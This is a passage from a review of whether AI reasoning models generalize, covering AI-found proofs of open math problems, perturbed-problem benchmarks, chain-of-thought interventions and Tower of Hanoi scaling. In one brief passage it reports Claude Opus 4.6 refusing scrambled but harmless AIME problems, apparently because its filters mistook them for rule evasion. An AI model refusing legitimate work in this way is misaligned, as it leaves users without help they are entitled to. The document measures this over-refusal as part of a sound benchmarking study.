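More powerful systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the same Olympiad (Binder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 of the 42 points (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The weak proofs of mid-2025 therefore showed a limitation of the public models, not of reasoning models in general.

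### From hard problems to open ones

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult math problems with answers that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3, 24% after it and 40.7% for 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch keeps the problems private, which makes contamination less likely, but Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on private benchmarks and that some organizations have had special access.

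A FrontierMath problem still has an answer that its writer knows. Todd had expected such problems to be much easier for models than ones that need a new insight. Many others had expected the same. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten research questions right in the second round of a test called First Proof (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. OpenAI began training a new model on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 that model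 had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and more than 100 other problems.

OpenAI published 372 results on October 6. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function except a well-understood family lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers a wider class of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

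On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. Every matrix acting on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has an eigenvector, so it maps the line through that vector into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

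Binder tried to measure the scale of the change by ranking open problems according to how often mathematical papers mention them in titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, all by AI or by people relying heavily on it. The previous record for a full year was four.

### What a new proof shows

Solving an open problem is much stronger evidence of generalization than a high exam score, because a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written. This holds only if the problem really was open. Obscure problems often turn out to have a published solution that was overlooked, which could not happen with the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 turned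 out to be in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but those answers were already in print too.

A new theorem can still come from familiar methods. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) considers the models' absorption of all past mathematics, which no person can match, a key ingredient. Such a model might connect results that no single mathematician knows. This would be an impressive generalization to a new combination of skills, but it would not require a new strategy.

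Early readings suggest that some of the proofs go further. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, describes the central construction in OpenAI's proof as "a completely new bizarre code" and says that it is neither of the codes one would expect (messages quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Another of the 372 results answers a question about quantum computing that Aaronson helped pose in 2007. The answer is the opposite of what most experts expected, so the model did not simply repeat the prevailing opinion. However, Aaronson wrote in October that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

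*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the estimates from theorems in the literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove, and for these it relies on the computer-checked proof. The proof draws on published results, but it is too early to say how new its central idea is.

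Results so far do not support the idea that models are especially good at only one sort of problem, those settled by counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted in August that nearly all the famous problems models had solved were settled by counterexamples rather than proofs. In the larger sample since then, Binder finds that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of those that people resolved over the previous decade.

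### Guidance from people

The amount of human help varied. Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). At least in its early stages, that result is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. For the invariant subspace problem, the model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

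Fluid dynamics is the most disputed case. Shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related results obtained with Alpöge. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) traces their work to a program begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave the two considerable credit for the ideas. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the strategy, and the solution is weaker evidence that a model can find such a solution alone.

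Most of OpenAI's October results needed far less guidance. The company said they came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Goldberg describes the same approach, in which the user names a problem, may suggest earlier papers to build on, and tells the model to keep trying and check its results. This approach has solved some problems that Goldberg had attempted without success, though it doesn't work on every problem. People still choose the question and sometimes the papers, but they don't supply the argument.

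### Search and automatic checking

More attempts make success more likely, but they help little if the chance of success on each attempt is tiny. Over 10,000 independent attempts, a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in a billion has a 0.001% chance. Random writing would be far less likely still to produce a long proof, because there are so many possible wrong turns. Even a very large search therefore works only if the model already tends to produce promising steps on problems whose solutions were not in its training data.

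Most of the searches were small. The average October result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Binder estimates that computing cost an average of $110 per problem solved, based on nine problems with usable data, but warns that the estimate is very uncertain. The Navier–Stokes search was an outlier at $2.7 million. Live Science reported that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on it for 88 hours.

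A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts. About two-thirds of Binder's top 300 problems remain open, and we can't tell from the count how many of those the companies tried. Testing models on a fixed set of problems with a fixed budget would give a proper success rate. Burnham describes such a test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026.

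Automatic checking matters more than the number of attempts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the day after its release. It reports that Lean's standard library states the hypothesis correctly and that the code compiles. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one in the library, and several checkers written in different languages accepted the proof. By November 25, Anthropic researchers and Claude had produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. The invariant subspace proof passed three kernels.

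Comparing the theorem stated in the Lean code with the one in the paper is essential, because the kernel checks only that the code proves the theorem it states. About 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI released did not state the theorem in the accompanying paper, according to Novaknown. The company withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. Some of the October results had no Lean proof.

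### Where no checker exists

A model that finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts is very useful with a reliable checker, because 300 independent attempts will include a correct proof about 95% of the time. Someone who asks the same model once and has no checker will get a wrong answer 99% of the time. Medical and legal questions rarely come with a checker comparable to Lean, which verifies formal proofs. Solved open problems mostly reflect pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, so they are strong evidence that a model can solve new problems but weak evidence that any particular answer is right.

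The proofs are also in mathematics, a subject on which developers train reasoning models heavily. A new theorem therefore tests whether a model can combine what it has learned in new ways, and perhaps find new strategies, but not whether it can work in an unfamiliar field. Success on hard problems also does not guarantee success on easy ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Olympiad gold medals with a study by Apple researchers in which accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple tasks.

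Performance is uneven within mathematical research as well. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes mathematical work about 50% more productive, although it often finishes in minutes tasks that used to take hours. The work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganizing the argument until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some parts of it. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences likewise expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions and judging whether AI results are reliable, according to a report quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

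OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture is uneven in the same way. Its proof came with a Lean certificate, but Lean does not check the exposition. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its citations "often irrelevant and confusing".

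## Familiar problems with changed numbers or wording

The mildest shift changes a problem's numbers, names or phrasing but not its method or difficulty. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on both versions.

The best-known early test is GSM-Symbolic (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. They also found that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%, as Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Changing the names and numbers alone had a less certain effect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated that part of the experiment and found a statistically significant effect in 40% of the models tested. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from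 69.0% to 61.1%, with a p-value of 0.024 before correction and 0.432 after. Most models in the original study predate reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about how reasoning models handle these changes.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Models have had more trouble with a much simpler question. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tell the model that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and ask how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They call this the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem and use four variations of it.

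| Variation | What the model reads about Alice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

They ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, variation and prompt type. One prompt asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and double-check, and a third allowed only the final answer. With all three, GPT-4 was almost always right on variation 4 and almost always wrong on variation 3. Chance can't explain this, since the standard error of a success rate over 30 trials is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 0.09. The most common wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out. Majority voting doesn't help on a variation where most attempts make this mistake.

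To find out whether the models had trouble with the language or the arithmetic, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and asked three easier questions, with 60 trials for each variation:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that scored near zero on the original question did well on these, and the large differences between variations mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because, in variation 3, it has the same opening sentence and the same answer, 5, as the original. So the models could read the numbers, add one and treat Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

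These controls are reported for conventional models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, not for reasoning models. The variations also change the order of brothers and sisters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order or the numbers caused the swings. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time. A slight preference for M over M + 1 can then produce a success rate near zero, although Nezhurina and colleagues report the same main pattern at other settings.

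### Reasoning models on the same kind of question

The original question had been public since May 2024, so Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on other versions. In one example from AIW Friends, Alice has 3 male friends and 6 female friends. All of them, including Alice, are friends with one another and have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the men has, and the answer is again M + 1, or 7. The AIW Friends test had six variations, and the scores below are averages.

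| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.588 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.700 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.636 | 0.529 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.417 | 0.150 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.107 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.690 | 0.070 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.726 | 0.003 |

R1 did better on AIME than on a question many children could answer, and its success rate differed widely across the six variations. Training on long chains of thought still clearly helped. The largest conventional models averaged well below 0.2 on AIW Friends and two harder versions, including DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1.

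The strangest result is that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong nearly every time. This looks more like one consistent misreading than a series of unrelated mistakes. Neither its size nor distillation can fully explain this, because the best score in the table came from s1.1-32B, another Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples from R1.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview fluctuated only a little and averaged above 0.7. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out contamination, since OpenAI has not published the training data. They found that o1-preview varied more on a harder version about two overlapping circles of colleagues, where only one number changes, scoring below 0.6 on one variation and above 0.8 on another. But if each rate comes from 30 trials, 0.6 and 0.8 are only about 1.7 standard errors apart, and the highest and lowest of six rates will differ somewhat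 by chance.

Nezhurina and colleagues concede that their variations are not diverse enough. The main versions all have the answer M + 1, and most depend on the same step, counting a person whom the opening sentence uses as the reference point. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can do well on AIME and still have a basic weakness, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

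### Mastering one version and failing a near copy

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice question. It almost always answered the original correctly, as well as a version with Bob in Alice's place. Its accuracy dropped sharply when Nezhurina and colleagues tested it on AIW Extended, a new version that describes two siblings. In one variation, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the model has to say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, Bob and his 6 brothers.

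They suspected that the original question had entered Claude's training data, but they couldn't inspect the data. So they tried to produce the same pattern in a model they could train, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored close to zero on the original question. They fine-tuned it on generated examples of all four variations, mixed with ordinary instruction data. Its accuracy rose to nearly 1 on most variations, and it also did well on the version that replaced Alice with Bob, but it still failed on AIW Extended.

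The experiment shows that a model trained on one template can get high, stable scores on that template without learning to solve a closely related problem. It doesn't prove that this happened to Claude. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small conventional model that learned from supervised examples, so the result may not hold for a large model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of different problems.

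### Broader collections of reworded problems

Tests with more varied problems have found much smaller drops. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) compares 130 mathematics problems with 520 reworded versions of the same difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.69% to 96.92%, a difference equivalent to one problem in 130. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which almost never solved AIW Friends, fell only from 79.98% to 78.85%, so its failure on that problem evidently does not reflect a general inability to cope with new wording. Smaller models lost more, with drops of 6.0 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 9.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

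*GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of GSM8K stories but keeps the numbers and calculations. All the models tested, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, tended to be less accurate when the new story was less similar to the original.

In a 2026 study, Golsefid applied graded changes to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, producing 4,473 tests. The study used four older models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger ones handled paraphrases, spelling mistakes and changed layouts well. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the text also contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the task. This may not be a failure of reasoning, since developers train these models to follow instructions. All four also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, which they tended to answer with a number instead of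 pointing out the problem.

### When the familiar method stops working

Changing the numbers in a familiar problem tests whether a model can reuse a method. Other tests make an equally small edit to the text so that the method no longer works, then check whether the model still applies it.

For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made both kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit consecutively, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the altered problem wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three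 of those ten, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Same method still works | Different method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |

These three reasoning models lost almost nothing when the old method still worked, and 14 to 16 points when it didn't. But the larger drop has two causes, because the annotators were asked to make problems that needed harder skills as well as different ones. To separate them, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorization, meaning the model used the original method or assumptions where they no longer applied. If that share held for all its errors, memorization would lower o1-mini's score by about nine points out of 100. With only 20 cases, however, the true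 share could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

The drops were far larger on RoR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025). It has 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at elementary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must say when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Yan and colleagues told their annotators that changing only the numbers was not enough, because models already handled such changes well.

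| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, told to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |

The models may have treated the change as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to mean, as a person might well do when asked how long two cars driving apart will take to meet. Yan and colleagues therefore added a prompt saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score by 11 points, so some of its errors may well have been attempts to correct the user, but most of the gap remained. The prompt is an imperfect check because 32 of the text problems have no solution, and telling a model that a problem is correct could encourage it to look for one.

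Thinking longer did not help on these problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the altered versions with a long chain of thought and 26.8% without one. GPT-4.5, which doesn't write long chains of thought, scored 26.6%, slightly more than R1.

### Models from 2026

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tested newer models in a similar way in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). They took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

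Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people did the reverse, averaging 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. The size of the drop varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and usually switched to the literal reading.

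Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This fits the idea that remembering the original answer interferes with solving the altered riddle.

The main limitation is that none of the models used its thinking mode and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results cover only 2026 models answering quickly. Given the RoR-Bench results, we can't assume that a long chain of thought would fix the problem. Prompts that encouraged thinking did help in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which used 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, but they did not eliminate the gap.

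Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues did allow long reasoning in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026). They altered the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes replaced words with their opposites and defined the new meanings. Others reversed the words, mixed in a second problem letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original text for every change except a simple one that inserted double negatives.

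| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came from refusing to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. All the models handled vocabulary changes fairly well, and the open-weight ones had the most trouble with rearranged text. Scrambled letters produce token sequences unlike those of ordinary writing. Decoding also uses up tokens in the chain of thought, and any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect the extra work rather than the unfamiliar appearance. At least for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, surface changes to a mathematics problem now do little harm on average.

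### Errors inserted into the chain of thought

All these tests change the question, but von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed the model's reasoning instead, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B and several distilled from R1. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with smaller sets in science and logic.

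The researchers cut each chain of thought off at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and edited it in one of seven ways, such as inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of a chain of thought about something else. The model then continued from there eight times and passed if at least five of the answers were correct.

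The models nearly always recovered. After a paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution, one distilled Qwen model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered more than 99% of the time, even after up to five wrong steps with time to reason between them. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average.

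One likely reason that models can recover from inserted errors but failed on Alice's brother and the two cars is that an inserted error conflicts with the question, which the model can still check against. If the model has misread the question, checking later steps against that reading won't reveal the mistake. The choice of problems also matters, since von Recum and colleagues used only ones that the models could already solve.

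Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage of any edit, even though it introduced no errors. Another language model reworded the whole chain of thought up to the cut while keeping its content. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". After the rewrite, the share was under 8%, and the reasoning models continued in the same confident style. When the rewrite came early, the chain of thought became about 60% shorter in four of five models, and accuracy fell.

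The rewrite changed much more text than the other edits did, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause. To test this more directly, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. This raised the share of problems passed by 3 points after an early rewrite, and by more than 20 points after an unrelated chain of thought was inserted early on.

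## Larger instances of a known problem

A puzzle can also grow while its rules stay the same. The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with four disks also works with ten, although ten disks take far more moves. Researchers like such puzzles because they can generate any size and have a program check every move. As with the octagon and the dodecagon, though, accuracy may drop because larger puzzles take more work, not because they are unfamiliar. Researchers can guarantee that a size is new to a model only by controlling its training data. OMEGA controls only the fine-tuning data, while some experiments on small models control all the training data.

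### Four puzzles that grow

The best-known test of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed at size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
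| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 when n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to n |

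"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and R1 with its conventional counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator played out each list of moves and rejected it if any move broke the rules.

On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize in planning tasks.

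In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers for exactly such large, tedious problems, and that Herbert Simon solved this one with AI in 1957. That is a fair complaint about the models' reliability, but a failure that people share can't show that models lack a kind of reasoning that people have.

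### River crossings with no solution

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and could go wrong as early as move 4.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three people, which cannot get more than five pairs across, so models given six or more pairs scored zero on a puzzle with no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version of their paper and replied that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs anyway.

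Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable crossings only. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so the early failure does not occur in every reasoning model of 2025. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat.

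The 100-pair crossing is easier than it sounds. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule is never broken, and the crossing takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 trips. This routine fails with three seats because only one complete pair fits in the boat, and very few sequences of trips work for five pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, though a correct list of nearly 200 trips shows that a reasoning model can sustain a simple pattern for many steps.

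### Output limits and shrinking effort

As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how models scale their effort.

Lawsen proposed that the models were running out of tokens, or acting as if they were. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which is over the limit, so Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in a revised comment that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that models cut their answers short even though they have tokens left. In one outside replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer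 too long.

A choice to abbreviate the list of moves could explain the shorter chains of thought, but it does not fit the mistakes well. A model that only abbreviates should produce a correct list that stops early, but the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

To keep each answer short, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often repeating legal moves in endless loops. These results make it unlikely that an output limit caused the collapse. But the model still had to make a long run of correct moves, because a mistake in any of the short answers spoils the solution.

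Lawsen also asked several models for a program instead of a list of moves. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct Lua function that prints all 32,767 moves of the solution for 15 disks. The function calls itself to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it. Since this program appears in many programming textbooks, a model could write it from memory. The result shows that the models had the method available, which is different from being able to carry it out move by move.

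### The arithmetic of long execution

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the other moves, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting t moves right in a row is p^t.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

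Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy per move, that chance falls from 77% with eight disks to 60%, 36%, 13% and 1.7% with twelve. A graph of success against the number of disks shows what looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's method and accuracy per move stay the same. A collapse alone therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the algorithm.

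Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error, and one with 99.99% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 6,931. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows tasks ten times as long, but in the Tower of Hanoi this adds only about three disks.

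Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common words, followed by a list of words whose numbers the model had to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

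| Model | Steps in one answer | Accuracy per step this implies, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

An ordinary benchmark of short questions would not reveal the difference between 99.81% and 99.99%. Chains of thought made a large difference here, with R1 managing over 100 steps and DeepSeek-V3 only a few when it had to answer directly. The task is somewhat easier than the Tower of Hanoi because a model can add up parts of the list separately and then combine the sums.

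This arithmetic also bears on another Apple finding. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than inventing one. But if a model can already produce the method and makes mistakes carrying it out, supplying the method won't help. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it correctly still had to find the solution.

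### What independent errors leave unexplained

The positions of the mistakes imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate per move with eight disks than with five, even near the start. If its first wrong move with eight disks typically comes by about move 50, its error rate is roughly 2% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, yet it nearly always solved it. Shojaee and colleagues also saw failures before move 50 with twelve disks in a model that could make more than 100 correct moves with ten.

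A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and found that per-turn accuracy declined as the conversation went on. To see why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers. So this effect explains the decline in conventional models better than the collapse in reasoning models.

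The mistakes don't come from the random choice of tokens either. When Shojaee and colleagues set R1 to always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it still solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an account in which errors are not independent. To choose each token, a model gives more weight to some parts of the preceding text than to others, a process called attention. Raju and Netrapalli assume that these weights are always slightly off, that the small deviations add up over a long text, and that a wrong token appears once the sum crosses a threshold. Because the text consists of the same few symbols over and over, the deviations tend to point the same way instead of canceling out. From this they derive the accuracy a on a task of length c:

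a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

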